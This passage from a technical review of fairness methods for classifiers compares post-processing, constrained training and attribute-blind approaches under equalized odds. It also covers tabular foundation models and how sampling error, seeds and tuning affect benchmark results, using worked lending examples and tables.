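Performance was measured by either accuracy or the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. The gap was the difference between groups in either true positive rates or acceptance rates. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 has a distance of 0.158 from the ideal. The better of the two post-processing methods was closer to the ideal than the best pre-processing method in 72.8 percent of matched comparisons, and closer than the best constrained-training method in 79.2 percent. Its average advantages in distance were 0.020 and 0.029, respectively.

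Each comparison held the dataset, type of classifier, privacy level and random seed fixed, which largely removes differences in the base model. The methods still differed in how much violation remained, because the benchmark did not vary each method's limit to trace a frontier. The distance formula combines accuracy and violation by fixing how much accuracy a smaller violation is worth, so someone who values accuracy more could rank the methods differently. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also tried 25 combinations of other settings for exponentiated gradient and for grid search, which had little effect on the results.

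Post-processing seemed to have an advantage because it used real, held-out records to decide which predictions to change, while the other methods learned only from synthetic ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore repeated the test with private synthetic records for this step too. The noise had more effect when ε was below 1, but the two post-processing methods still offered the best tradeoffs overall. They attribute this to post-processing correcting predictions directly, without having to learn what fairness requires from distorted data.

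The benchmark measured gaps between groups in true positive rate and overall accuracy but not in false positive rate, so it did not cover full equalized odds. Compared with models trained on the same synthetic data without a fairness method, the fairness interventions reduced the gap in true positive rates by 0.12 on average but widened the gap in accuracy by 0.02.

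## How the model class and access to the protected attribute change the result

Cruz and Hardt's advice to post-process the most accurate model assumes that a lender can train a flexible model and may use each applicant's group in its decisions. Some lenders need a short scorecard, and the law bars some from using race in the decision. Either restriction can change which method works best.

### When the best simple model is a bad start

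Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which post-processing fails badly. In a lending version with 1,000 applicants, it looks like this:

| Group | Credit record | Applicants | Would repay | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Good | 370 | 360 | 97% |
| a | Bad | 130 | 90 | 69% |
| b | Good | 130 | 40 | 31% |
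| b | Bad | 370 | 10 | 3% |

If the lender's model may use only one input, ordinary training picks group membership, because it predicts repayment correctly for 900 applicants and the credit record does so for only 800. The classifier then accepts everyone in group a and rejects everyone in group b, so its equalized-odds violation is 1, the largest possible.

This model gives everyone in a group the same score, so post-processing only lets the lender set an acceptance rate for each group and choose applicants at random. Equalized odds requires the two rates to be equal, and accuracy is then 50 percent whatever the rate. Constrained training within the same model class instead selects a classifier that uses the credit record. That classifier is 80 percent accurate, with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups.

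Woodworth and colleagues state the result in terms of the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If predicting repayment from the group alone is wrong for a share ε of applicants, and predicting it from the record alone is wrong for 2ε, the post-processed model has an error of 1/4 and the best fair one-input model has an error of at most 2ε − 4ε². With ε = 0.1, as in the table, this bound is 0.16.

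The example is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that post-processing is near-optimal when the score is close to Bayes-optimal. The Bayes-optimal score uses both inputs and takes the four values in the last column. A threshold between 0.69 and 0.97 in group a, and between 0.03 and 0.31 in group b, accepts exactly the people with good records. Group thresholds on this score therefore reproduce the 80 percent classifier. The one-input model does not use the credit record, so no threshold on its score can separate people by record.

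A flexible model can lose the same information if it outputs only decisions. The most accurate rule using both inputs still accepts all of group a and rejects all of group b, because 0.69 is above one half and 0.31 is below it. Post-processing those decisions again gives 50 percent. The lender also can't detect the problem from accuracy, since the one-input and two-input models are both 90 percent accurate. Their squared errors are different (0.090 and 0.075), so a lender choosing a model to post-process should compare the quality of the scores as well as the accuracy of the decisions.

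Real data might resemble the example when a model has very few inputs and the group, or a close stand-in for it, is the best predictor of the outcome. A strong penalty on the size of a linear model's weights, a common protection against overfitting, can have the same effect. Woodworth and colleagues show that with a tight enough cap on the weights, the best linear model puts all its weight on the group. Leaving the group out of the inputs would solve the problem here, but not if another feature, such as neighbourhood, identified the group almost perfectly. Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of such cases in their data. Gradient boosting is less likely to discard weaker features because it can keep adding trees that use them after it has exploited the strongest one.

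Woodworth and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by training a classifier on half the data under a loose equalized-odds constraint, then post-processing it on the other half to reduce the remaining violation. They prove that this procedure makes nearly the best possible use of a limited sample, but that finding the constrained classifier is computationally intractable in general. For a weaker criterion that concerns only correlations, they show that fitting the best linear model and correcting it afterwards works as well as imposing the criterion during training.

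### Trees, linear models and neural networks

In the 11,000-model study, gradient boosting produced the most accurate model on every census task, and no logistic regression came close to the best frontiers. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared base models more broadly in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, training over 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and two ACS tasks. They divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex.

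The comparison included gradient boosting, random forests, logistic regression, ordinary neural networks and three fairness methods applied to gradient boosting. It also included neural networks trained by distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss on the hardest reweighting of the training data instead of the average loss. Tree ensembles matched or beat all the others on overall accuracy, accuracy for the worst-off group and the accuracy gap between groups. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy in two cases, but neither difference was statistically significant.

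Tree ensembles also needed less tuning. When Gardner and colleagues ranked each model's settings from best to worst, worst-group accuracy declined more slowly for tree ensembles than for the other methods. Tree ensembles were also faster to train. On the study's largest dataset, 12,000 gradient boosting runs took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of one robust neural network took 58 days on a GPU.

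These results are only limited evidence about equalized odds, because two groups can have equal accuracy and very different true positive rates, as in the first lending example. Tree ensembles are therefore a good source of scores for group thresholds, but there is no reason to expect them to satisfy equalized odds by themselves. The study also cannot separate the effect of trees from that of the training objective, because the robust methods it tested work only with models such as neural networks.

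### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models now compete with gradient boosting on accuracy, but their violations follow no clear pattern. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, compared one such model, TabPFN, with three older kinds of model on samples of 500 people. On Adult, TabPFN and a random forest were both 86 percent accurate with a violation of 0.29, averaged over race and sex. Logistic regression was 83 percent accurate with a violation of 0.25. On a law school dataset, all the models were 90 or 91 percent accurate, but the violation ranged from 0.33 for the random forest to 0.49 for TabPFN.

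Two teams have tried to build fairness into such models. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained FairPFN on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal systems, each with a two-valued protected attribute. For each system, they generated the ordinary outcome and a second version with the attribute's influence removed. FairPFN learned to predict the second version from data containing only the first. Its target is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, but it is not counterfactually fair if group membership affects the outcome.

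The second model, FairTFM, comes from the August 2026 paper *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* and targets group criteria such as equalized odds. It was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with a randomly chosen column as the protected attribute. One part of the network predicts the outcome, and another predicts the protected attribute from the network's internal representation of each person. Training adjusts this representation to make the first prediction more accurate and the second less accurate, and a weight λ sets how much the second counts. FairTFM receives the protected attribute of the labelled examples but not of the person it is classifying, so it is attribute-blind.

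The table gives averages over 120 ACS tasks, one for each combination of the five prediction problems, eight states and three protected attributes. The unconstrained models also had no access to the protected attribute when they made predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 77.1% | 0.140 |
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.147 |
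| Gradient boosting | 74.4% | 0.144 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.134 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.078 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.072 |

Accuracy varies by more than four points among the unconstrained models, but the equalized odds violation hardly changes. The older models used default settings, so careful tuning would probably narrow the gap between gradient boosting and the foundation models.

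FairTFM with λ = 10 beats FairPFN on both measures, although the two differ in size and training data as well as in their fairness targets. But FairTFM may be no more accurate than a simple alternative with the same violation. The alternative uses TabICLv2 for a random share of people and predicts the larger class for everyone else, so it also requires no knowledge of anyone's group. Always predicting the larger class is about 64 percent accurate on average over the five national ACS tasks. If the same holds in these eight states, mixing at random to match FairTFM's three violations would give accuracies of about 73.2, 71.1 and 70.7 percent, compared with 72.9, 71.1 and 68.8 percent for FairTFM.

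This comparison is rough and partly reflects FairTFM's small network. An equally small network trained without the fairness components reached about the same accuracy as FairTFM with λ = 0.7 but had a larger violation, so the fairness training has an effect. Some earlier FairTFM checkpoints had better tradeoffs than those in the table. A larger network trained in the same way might improve on random mixing.

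On 12 further tasks from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and other datasets, FairTFM with λ = 10 was 73.4 percent accurate with an equalized odds violation of 0.025, while FairPFN was 73.7 percent accurate with a violation of 0.062. Gradient boosting was 78.0 percent accurate with a violation of 0.099 when unconstrained, and 77.8 percent accurate with a violation of 0.083 when trained with exponentiated gradient. The constrained model's violation stayed between 0.083 and 0.090 for every limit from 0.01 to 0.90, so these runs don't show how accuracy changes as the violation falls. The default trees may have fitted the training records so closely that the gaps between groups in those records were already small, leaving the constraint little to correct.

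### The value of knowing the group

Group thresholds require the protected attribute of every new applicant, while the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues needs it only during training.

A lender that may use the protected attribute can always ignore it, so the best attribute-aware frontier is never worse than the best attribute-blind one. The size of any advantage depends on the data. In the example from Woodworth and colleagues, there is no advantage at exact equalized odds, because the best fair classifier uses only the credit record.

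In the first lending example, by contrast, access to the group makes a large difference. Every applicant scores either 0.8 or 0.2. Group a has 700 high scorers and 300 low scorers, and group b has the reverse. A lender that can use group membership can reach 71 percent accuracy under exact equalized odds. Without it, the lender must treat equal scores equally, and can equalize the error rates only by accepting high and low scorers at the same rate, which lowers accuracy to 50 percent.

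Most real datasets lie between these extremes because other features partly reveal the group. Suppose the lender also knows each applicant's neighbourhood, which indicates the right group for some share of people and otherwise has nothing to do with scores or repayment. The best attribute-blind classifier with exact equalized odds then has this accuracy:

| Share of people whose neighbourhood indicates the right group | Accuracy |
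|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50.0% |
| 60% | 61.3% |
| 75% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 71.0% |

Even a mediocre proxy recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it treats some people as members of the wrong group. At 75 percent, the lender refuses about 26 of group b's 300 high scorers because they live in neighbourhoods typical of group a. The attribute-aware rule refuses none of them.

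Modern models can find such proxies. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and its predictions were correct for 77 percent of people on ACSIncome, 91 percent on ACSPublicCoverage and 64 percent on ACSEmployment. Unlike the neighbourhood in the example, these features also help to predict the outcome, so the table only roughly shows how useful the proxies are.

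Trying to remove group information from the features can increase unfairness. Kenfack and colleagues applied the correlation remover, which adjusts each feature according to the person's group. TabPFN could then identify the group with 100 percent accuracy, because the adjustment left a recognizable pattern. On ACSIncome, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.14 to 0.26. The adjustment also requires knowing every new applicant's group, so the method is attribute-aware even though the final model never receives the attribute. Adjusting only the labelled examples avoided the leak and reduced unfairness.

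Another method from the same paper worked better. It gives TabPFN only the labelled examples whose group is hard to predict from the other features. On Adult, this cut the gap in true positive rates from 8.8 to 3.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 82.1 percent.

### Attribute-blind training and hidden proxies

Lipton and colleagues argue that attribute-blind training gives a worse tradeoff than group thresholds and treats individuals less sensibly. They prove that the tradeoff is worse when the constraint is on acceptance rates. Accepting more members of a group reduces accuracy least when the added members are those whose probabilities of a positive outcome are closest to one half among the rejected. Lowering the group's threshold accepts these members first. An attribute-blind classifier has to select people by features associated with the group, so it also changes decisions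 that reduce accuracy more.

If the features identify the group exactly, a sufficiently flexible attribute-blind classifier can reproduce any set of group thresholds, so withholding the attribute makes no practical difference. Lipton and colleagues add that this approach gives developers an incentive to collect features that reveal the group but are irrelevant to the outcome.

In a simulation of hiring, the constrained classifier learned to favour long hair. The constraint raised women's hiring rate from 26 to 105 percent of men's but lowered accuracy from 96 to 74 percent. Another experiment used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the experimenters created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59.

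A logistic regression trained on these labels admitted women at 71.4 percent of the rate for men. The covariance constraint raised this ratio to at most 77.6 percent. It changed 43 admissions to rejections, and five of the people it rejected were women whose other features resembled those of men. Separate thresholds for each group raised the ratio to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 percent while losing less than one more point of accuracy.

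The table below shows the same comparison on five public datasets. The ratio is the protected group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other group's. The last column gives the ratio for group thresholds at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Unconstrained accuracy (ratio) | Covariance constraint: accuracy (ratio) | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
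| Adult | Sex | 85% (31%) | 85% (29%) | 53% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 89% (82%) | 89% (102%) | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 82% (88%) | 74% (85%) | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 87% (65%) | 86% (69%) | 100% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 80% (49%) | 79% (84%) | 100% |

Group thresholds came much closer to equal acceptance rates than the covariance constraint did on every dataset except bank marketing, where both methods succeeded. But this comparison overstates the disadvantage of attribute-blind methods. On Adult and the credit card data, the covariance constraint failed to raise the ratio of acceptance rates, which suggests that covariance is a poor proxy for the acceptance gap. A better attribute-blind method might have narrowed the gap more.

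Lipton and colleagues also say that their results do not directly apply to criteria such as equal opportunity. Evidence from Zafar and colleagues supports the same conclusion for error rates, since their method lost more than eight points of accuracy on New York police stops when it could not use race. That experiment also used a linear model, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost without the protected attribute when the base model is gradient boosting.

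### Legal and privacy reasons for blindness

Lenders and employers may still have to decide without the protected attribute. Lipton and colleagues discuss Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination. Courts distinguish disparate treatment, which includes decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices that harm a protected group without justification. Using different thresholds for different groups risks a claim of disparate treatment, and using an unconstrained model risks a claim of disparate impact. Attribute-blind training is meant to avoid both.

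Attribute-blind training may not avoid disparate treatment, because disparate treatment also includes intentional discrimination through proxies, such as the literacy tests that US states once required of voters. Lipton and colleagues argue that a classifier that reconstructs the group from other features should be as legally suspect as one that uses the group directly. They acknowledge in favour of attribute-blind training that it resembles designing a fair test in advance, which fits the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

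Privacy can rule out group thresholds even where discrimination law allows them. A lender may have the protected attribute for a research sample but not for each new applicant. Attribute-blind methods, including FairTFM, can use such a sample. Kenfack and colleagues note that a model that predicts the missing attribute could be unlawful in some countries, and they use theirs only to select labelled examples.

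### Post-processing with an uncertain group

A lender that has only a noisy or estimated group label can still post-process, but it has to allow for errors in the label. In the example with two scores, the attribute-aware rule refuses 21 percent of group a's high scorers and accepts 21 percent of group b's low scorers. If the lender applies this rule to guessed group labels that are right 75 percent of the time, the violation falls only from 0.27 to 0.11. To reach zero, the lender has to raise both shares to 35 percent, which gives the 67.3 percent accuracy in the table above.

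*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) builds this kind of correction into the method of Hardt and colleagues so that it works with group labels randomly altered to protect privacy. A linear program sets an acceptance probability for each combination of original decision and recorded label, with constraints that equalize error rates across the true groups. The program can calculate these rates from the recorded groups' error rates because the probability that a label was altered is known.

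Estimating the group from features is harder, because nobody sets the error rate in advance. The estimates may also be wrong more often for people who would repay than for those who would default, in which case a lender could equalize the measured rates between groups and leave the true ones unequal.

The post-processing version of OptFair, by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts each person's threshold in proportion to their estimated probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to a single group. Someone whose features fit both groups about equally gets a threshold between those of the two groups. This makes better use of an uncertain estimate, but the lender still needs some records with the true group to train the estimator and check the resulting error rates.

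## How much results change with the data split, the seed and the tuning

A reported equalized odds violation is an estimate from a limited number of people and one training run. Changing the test set, training set, random seed or hyperparameters would change the estimate, and the change can be larger than the difference between two fairness methods.

### Sampling error in the violation

Classifier P, from the two-group example, had a true positive rate of 0.80 among 400 people in group A and 0.60 among 100 people in group B. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between test sets, is

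√(0.80 · 0.20 / 400 + 0.60 · 0.40 / 100) = √(0.0004 + 0.0024) = 0.053

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. The accuracy estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.011, because all 1,400 applicants contribute to it. On a plot of accuracy against violation, P's position is therefore about five times less certain along the violation axis.

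Group B's 100 positives account for 86 percent of the variance. Doubling the number of positives in group A would reduce the standard error only to 0.051, while doubling the number in group B would reduce it to 0.040. How precisely a test set measures the violation therefore depends mostly on the number of examples in the smallest combination of group and outcome, often the positives in a minority group with a low base rate, and much less on the total size of the test set.

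### Upward bias near zero

Chance inflates measured gaps most when the true violation is zero, because the measured value can then only be too high. Suppose a lender uses a rule with a true positive rate of exactly 0.70 and a false positive rate of exactly 0.175 in both groups. On a test set like the one above, the gaps in these rates have standard errors of 0.051 and 0.027. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the larger of the two absolute gaps averages

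√(2/π) · √(0.051² + 0.027²) = 0.046

A perfectly fair rule would therefore average a measured violation of 0.046, and fewer than one in twenty test sets would give a value below 0.01. This upward bias almost disappears for P, because chance rarely reverses a gap of 0.20 or makes the other gap exceed it. So small samples mainly distort the fair end of a frontier, making equalized odds look harder to reach than it is.

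Averaging the violation over many test sets does not remove the bias, because each measurement is too high on average. For a fixed classifier, a researcher can average each signed gap across the test sets and then take the larger absolute value. This is risky when a new classifier is trained on each split, because real violations that favour different groups would cancel out.

### Why a constraint can fail on new data

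The lender in this example would have to estimate the error rates before setting the rule. Suppose it uses 1,400 validation applicants and chooses the rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly by those estimates. Because the estimates contain errors, the true violation averages about 0.04, and it has more than a one in four chance of exceeding 0.05. The violation measured on a fresh test set of 1,400 people averages about 0.06.

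A looser limit has a similar problem. Allowing more violation raises accuracy, so the optimization usually chooses a rule that is exactly at the limit on the validation data. The rule's true violation is then above the limit about half the time. Choosing the most accurate of many models that meet the limit makes exceeding it more likely, because some of them meet it by luck.

Larger datasets mostly solve the problem. Cruz and Hardt had about 330,000 validation rows for ACSIncome. With the same mix of groups and outcomes as in the example, the standard errors would be about one fifteenth as large.

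Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose a safety margin for smaller samples. They calculate the worst gap that could arise if the population differed slightly from the sample. In the simplest version, each person's features may move by at most a distance δ, and a classifier is certain to stay within a limit ε if

measured gap + (share of people within δ of the decision boundary) / (share of people in the smaller compared group) ≤ ε

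Equal opportunity compares only the positives in each group. In the example, group B's positives are 7 percent of all applicants, so if 1 percent of applicants were within δ of the boundary, the margin would be 0.14. Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 applicants for home equity credit. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, as intended. But a margin as large as 0.14 could rule out many classifiers that are fair enough in practice.

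### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

Many papers attach a bootstrap interval to each result. To compute one, researchers resample the test set with replacement thousands of times, recalculate the equalized odds violation each time and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the values. The trained model stays the same, so the interval covers only the variation from sampling test rows, which is one of the four main sources of variation.

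| Source of variation | How to measure it | Included in a bootstrap on one test set? |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | Measure one trained model on different people | Yes |
| Training sample | Retrain on different records | No |
| Training seed | Retrain on the same records with different random numbers | No |
| Tuning | Repeat the search for settings | No |

A bootstrap interval is enough for a lender that has already chosen its model and wants to know how that model will treat new applicants from the same population. Comparing methods requires more, because anyone who adopts a method will train a new model. Cruz and Hardt report bootstrap intervals, although their random settings also give some idea of how much tuning matters.

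Repeated random splits change the training and test samples together, and often the seed too. To separate these effects, Ehyaei and colleagues ran two procedures on eight datasets, including Adult, ACS income data and MEPS. One trained a new classifier on each sample of 1,000 people, while the other trained a single classifier and measured it on repeated samples of 1,000. Over 10,000 repetitions of each, the fairness measures, including equalized odds, varied widely under both, so they can be unstable even when the model stays the same.

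Sampling error explains much of the variation in results. If a sample contains 500 people from each of two groups, a quarter of each group is positive, and both true positive rates are near 0.7, the gap between those rates has a standard error of about 0.058.

### Ten splits of five datasets

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, pointed out that the split affects results. They split each of five datasets at random ten times, using two thirds of the rows for training and one third for testing. The datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data (one for any rearrest and one for violent crime) and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case, which leave only about 39 people in each test set.

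They tested four fairness methods:

- the original covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which targets demographic parity
- logistic regression with a fairness penalty
- a pre-processing method that gives each feature the same distribution in every group
- a method that trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and adjusts them until acceptance rates are similar

For comparison, they also ran ordinary logistic regression, decision trees, naive Bayes and support vector machines.

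No algorithm was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset, and a single algorithm's results varied greatly from split to split. Friedler and colleagues plotted each algorithm's average on Adult with a rectangle showing the standard deviations of accuracy and fairness. When the protected attribute was sex, the covariance method seemed to balance the two best, but its fairness varied so much that they thought it might be a less desirable choice. Its variance was much larger when the groups combined race and sex.

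The test sample probably explains little of the spread on Adult. The test set is a third of the version of the dataset used, or about 10,000 people, roughly 3,300 of them women. If a classifier accepts 8 percent of women and 25 percent of men, the ratio of these rates is 0.32, with a standard error of only about 0.02. A large spread would therefore suggest that the covariance constraint produced quite different classifiers from similar training sets. This would fit the finding of Lohaus and colleagues that classifiers with the same covariance can have very different acceptance gaps.

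The study gives only indirect evidence about equalized odds. Its main fairness measure was disparate impact, the ratio of acceptance rates in the example above. Friedler and colleagues also recorded error rates by group, but they did not run Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. Their benchmark gives good reason to repeat the data split, as they recommend, but it does not show how much the equalized odds violation varies when each group has its own threshold.

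Data preparation also affected the study's results. Merging all non-white groups into one category consistently raised the accuracy of the pre-processing method combined with a support vector machine.

### Rankings after tuning

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, November 2024) examined seeds and tuning. It started from a 2023 benchmark by Han and colleagues, which had compared methods under a single group of settings and ranked HSIC first. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence between the protected attribute and the model's output.

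Ganesh and colleagues ran seven fairness methods, all forms of constrained training for neural networks, on seven datasets. They used seven combinations of network size, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each update). They also varied the random seed and tried three strengths for each fairness penalty.

The ranking on Adult changed with the settings, and two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some combinations. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while two that had looked mediocre produced good fairness scores. HSIC was also not clearly the best on COMPAS or German Credit. It estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch, and the batches for these small datasets were small.

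Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the undominated runs of each method. Several methods had competitive frontiers on almost every dataset, and all seven did on German Credit. They concluded that most methods perform comparably once tuned, and that the choice of settings can make one look superior. Their main plots used demographic parity, but they reported similar trends for equalized odds.

The evidence that rankings from one group of settings are unreliable is stronger than the evidence that the methods are equally good. Ganesh and colleagues judged the similarity from plots, and on German Credit, sampling error could hide substantial differences. Keeping the best of many runs also favors the methods whose results vary most, because they are more likely to do very well by chance. Ganesh and colleagues did not test post-processing, so their conclusion does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's.

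Two models with similar accuracy can make different decisions about the same person. Ganesh and colleagues measured this as "ambiguity", the share of people for whom at least two models in a set with similar accuracy give different predictions. The table gives some of their results under default settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equalized-odds penalty | Range across the seven fairness methods |
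|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.28–0.47 |
| COMPAS | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| German Credit | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55–0.87 |
| ACSIncome | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.32–0.75 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20–0.49 |

With the equalized-odds penalty, no person in the COMPAS data received the same prediction from every model. A person counts as ambiguous if even one model's prediction differs from the rest, so the share of ambiguous people tends to rise with the number of models. This share is not the rate at which two randomly chosen models disagree. But on Adult and both ACS tasks, individual decisions depended more on arbitrary details of training with all seven methods than with an ordinary model.

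### Small seed effects and large threshold effects

More recent measurements suggest that the training seed often matters less than other choices. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models with three seeds on five tabular datasets. They compared ordinary training with a method that makes the distribution of the model's internal representations the same in every group. The method targets demographic parity and can widen gaps in error rates. The table shows the range of the equalized-odds gap over the three seeds, after they removed half of the positives from the group with the lower base rate.

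| Dataset | Rows in the full test set | Ordinary training | Same distribution in every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 12,084 | 0.05 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Adult | 9,765 | 0.27–0.30 | 0.37–0.43 |
| Taiwan credit | 6,000 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.11–0.16 |
| COMPAS | 1,056 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Communities and Crime | 400 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.23–0.35 |

The seed hardly affects the comparison on the three largest datasets, but the ranges over seeds meet on the two smallest. Three seeds are too few to measure the spread well, and the ranges also leave out most of the sampling error. After the removal, the COMPAS test set has only about 80 white defendants who were rearrested. The gap between the true positive rates therefore has a standard error of about 0.06 if the rates are near one half, which is twice the full range over seeds for ordinary training.

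The decision threshold had a much larger effect than the seed. Parikh and colleagues normally chose the threshold that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. With thresholds chosen this way, the average gap on Adult was 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the other method. With a threshold of 0.5, the ranking reversed, and the gaps were 0.39 and 0.06. The other method accepted few people at that threshold, which left little room for a gap. Its accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 84 percent for ordinary training.

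Some fairness methods give nearly the same results whatever the seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a post-processing method for an early-warning system with 20 seeds. The error rates for gender and residency groups were identical in every run. Among the age groups, results varied only for the smallest, 778 people of unknown age, whose false positive rate varied by 0.005.

The estimates may still be imprecise, even though they vary little between seeds. The other age groups had false positive rates between 0.43 and 0.67. If the rate for the 778 people was in that range, its standard error would be at least 0.017, more than three times the variation between seeds.

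Sampling error can also change the result of an audit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) split Adult and COMPAS into training and test sets 20 times and compared the gap in acceptance rates with a fixed limit. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits. A test that accounted for group size consistently found no established violation, because its interval for the gap was always too wide. In another case, a large group's gap was below the limit, but the group had enough people to show that the gap was real. Neither approach is sufficient alone, because a small group may suffer a serious violation that the data cannot confirm, and a gap that is clearly real may be too small to matter.

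### Paired comparisons

Error bars for two methods can overlap even when one method is reliably better. Some splits are harder than others for every method, and this shared variation widens both error bars without affecting the difference between the methods. A paired comparison removes it by running both methods on the same splits and analysing the differences. In this constructed example, two methods have the same accuracy but different violations:

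| Split | Method 1 | Method 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.009 |

Method 2 had a smaller equalized odds violation than method 1 in every split, and the difference between the two methods varied much less across splits than the violations themselves. A plot with error bars of one standard deviation would obscure this, because the bars for 0.11 ± 0.04 and 0.09 ± 0.03 overlap.

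The six splits are not independent experiments, because they reuse the same records. Dividing the variance of the differences by the number of splits, J, therefore gives too small a standard error. A common correction multiplies the variance by

1/J + (test rows) / (training rows)

With six splits and twice as many training rows as test rows, the factor is 0.67 instead of 0.17. The corrected standard error is 0.007, twice the uncorrected one. The result still favours method 2, but the 95 percent interval for the difference, 0.001 to 0.039, barely excludes zero.

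Pairing also narrows the interval on a single test set. With group thresholds and a permitted violation of 0.05, accuracy in the two-group example falls from 80.7 to 79.4 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so treating them as independent gives an interval for the loss of −1.6 to 4.3 points. The two rules disagree on about 49 of the 1,400 applicants, of whom the new rule classifies 15 correctly and 34 incorrectly. Using only these disagreements gives an interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, which excludes zero.

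The bootstrap can be paired by using the same resampled people for both methods, as Parikh and colleagues did when they compared each method with ordinary training. This still measures only the uncertainty from the test sample. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), which uses text instead of tabular data, repeats the paired bootstrap for each of five training seeds and counts how many of the intervals include zero. If all or nearly all of them do, the study could not detect a change, but there may have been none or too few people to detect it.

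A study would need to give every method the same splits, retrain with several seeds in each split and repeat the tuning each time with the same budget to cover all four sources of variation. It would also need to compare the methods at the same equalized odds violation. This design requires far more training runs for exponentiated gradient than for group thresholds. It would be most useful on small datasets such as MEPS, where Cruz and Hardt's intervals were widest.

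## How far measured frontiers lie from the best achievable one

Repeating an experiment on many splits shows how reliably a method reaches its frontier, but not whether a better classifier exists. For a given population and set of features, the best achievable frontier is the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at each level of equalized-odds violation. Testing a method gives only a lower bound on this frontier. To find out how far the method falls below it, researchers need an estimate of the frontier that does not depend on training more fair classifiers.

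### An estimate of the optimum for demographic parity

*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* estimates the best achievable frontier. The paper is mainly about fair representations, which recode people's features to hide their group, but it also proves that the best tradeoff is the same for representations and classifiers when outcomes and decisions are yes or no. Two facts keep the problem small. People in the same group with the same probability of a positive outcome are interchangeable, so only the distribution of these probabilities within each group matters. Each code in an optimal recoding also needs to stand for at most one probability value from each group.

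The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a gradient boosting model separately for each of two groups, and calibrate its scores to match observed frequencies.
2. Sort each group's estimated probabilities into a histogram.
3. Search for the recoding of the histogram bins that gives the fewest errors while keeping the two groups' distributions of codes within a distance γ of each other.

For a classifier, γ is the largest allowed gap in acceptance rates. In the first lending example, where every applicant scores 0.8 or 0.2, an unconstrained lender accepts 70 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b. To accept equal shares, it must change 400 of its 2,000 decisions, and each change lowers the chance of a correct decision from 0.8 to 0.2. The best accuracy at γ = 0 is therefore

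0.80 − 0.6 · 400/2,000 = 0.68

Allowing a gap of 0.1 would raise it to 0.71.

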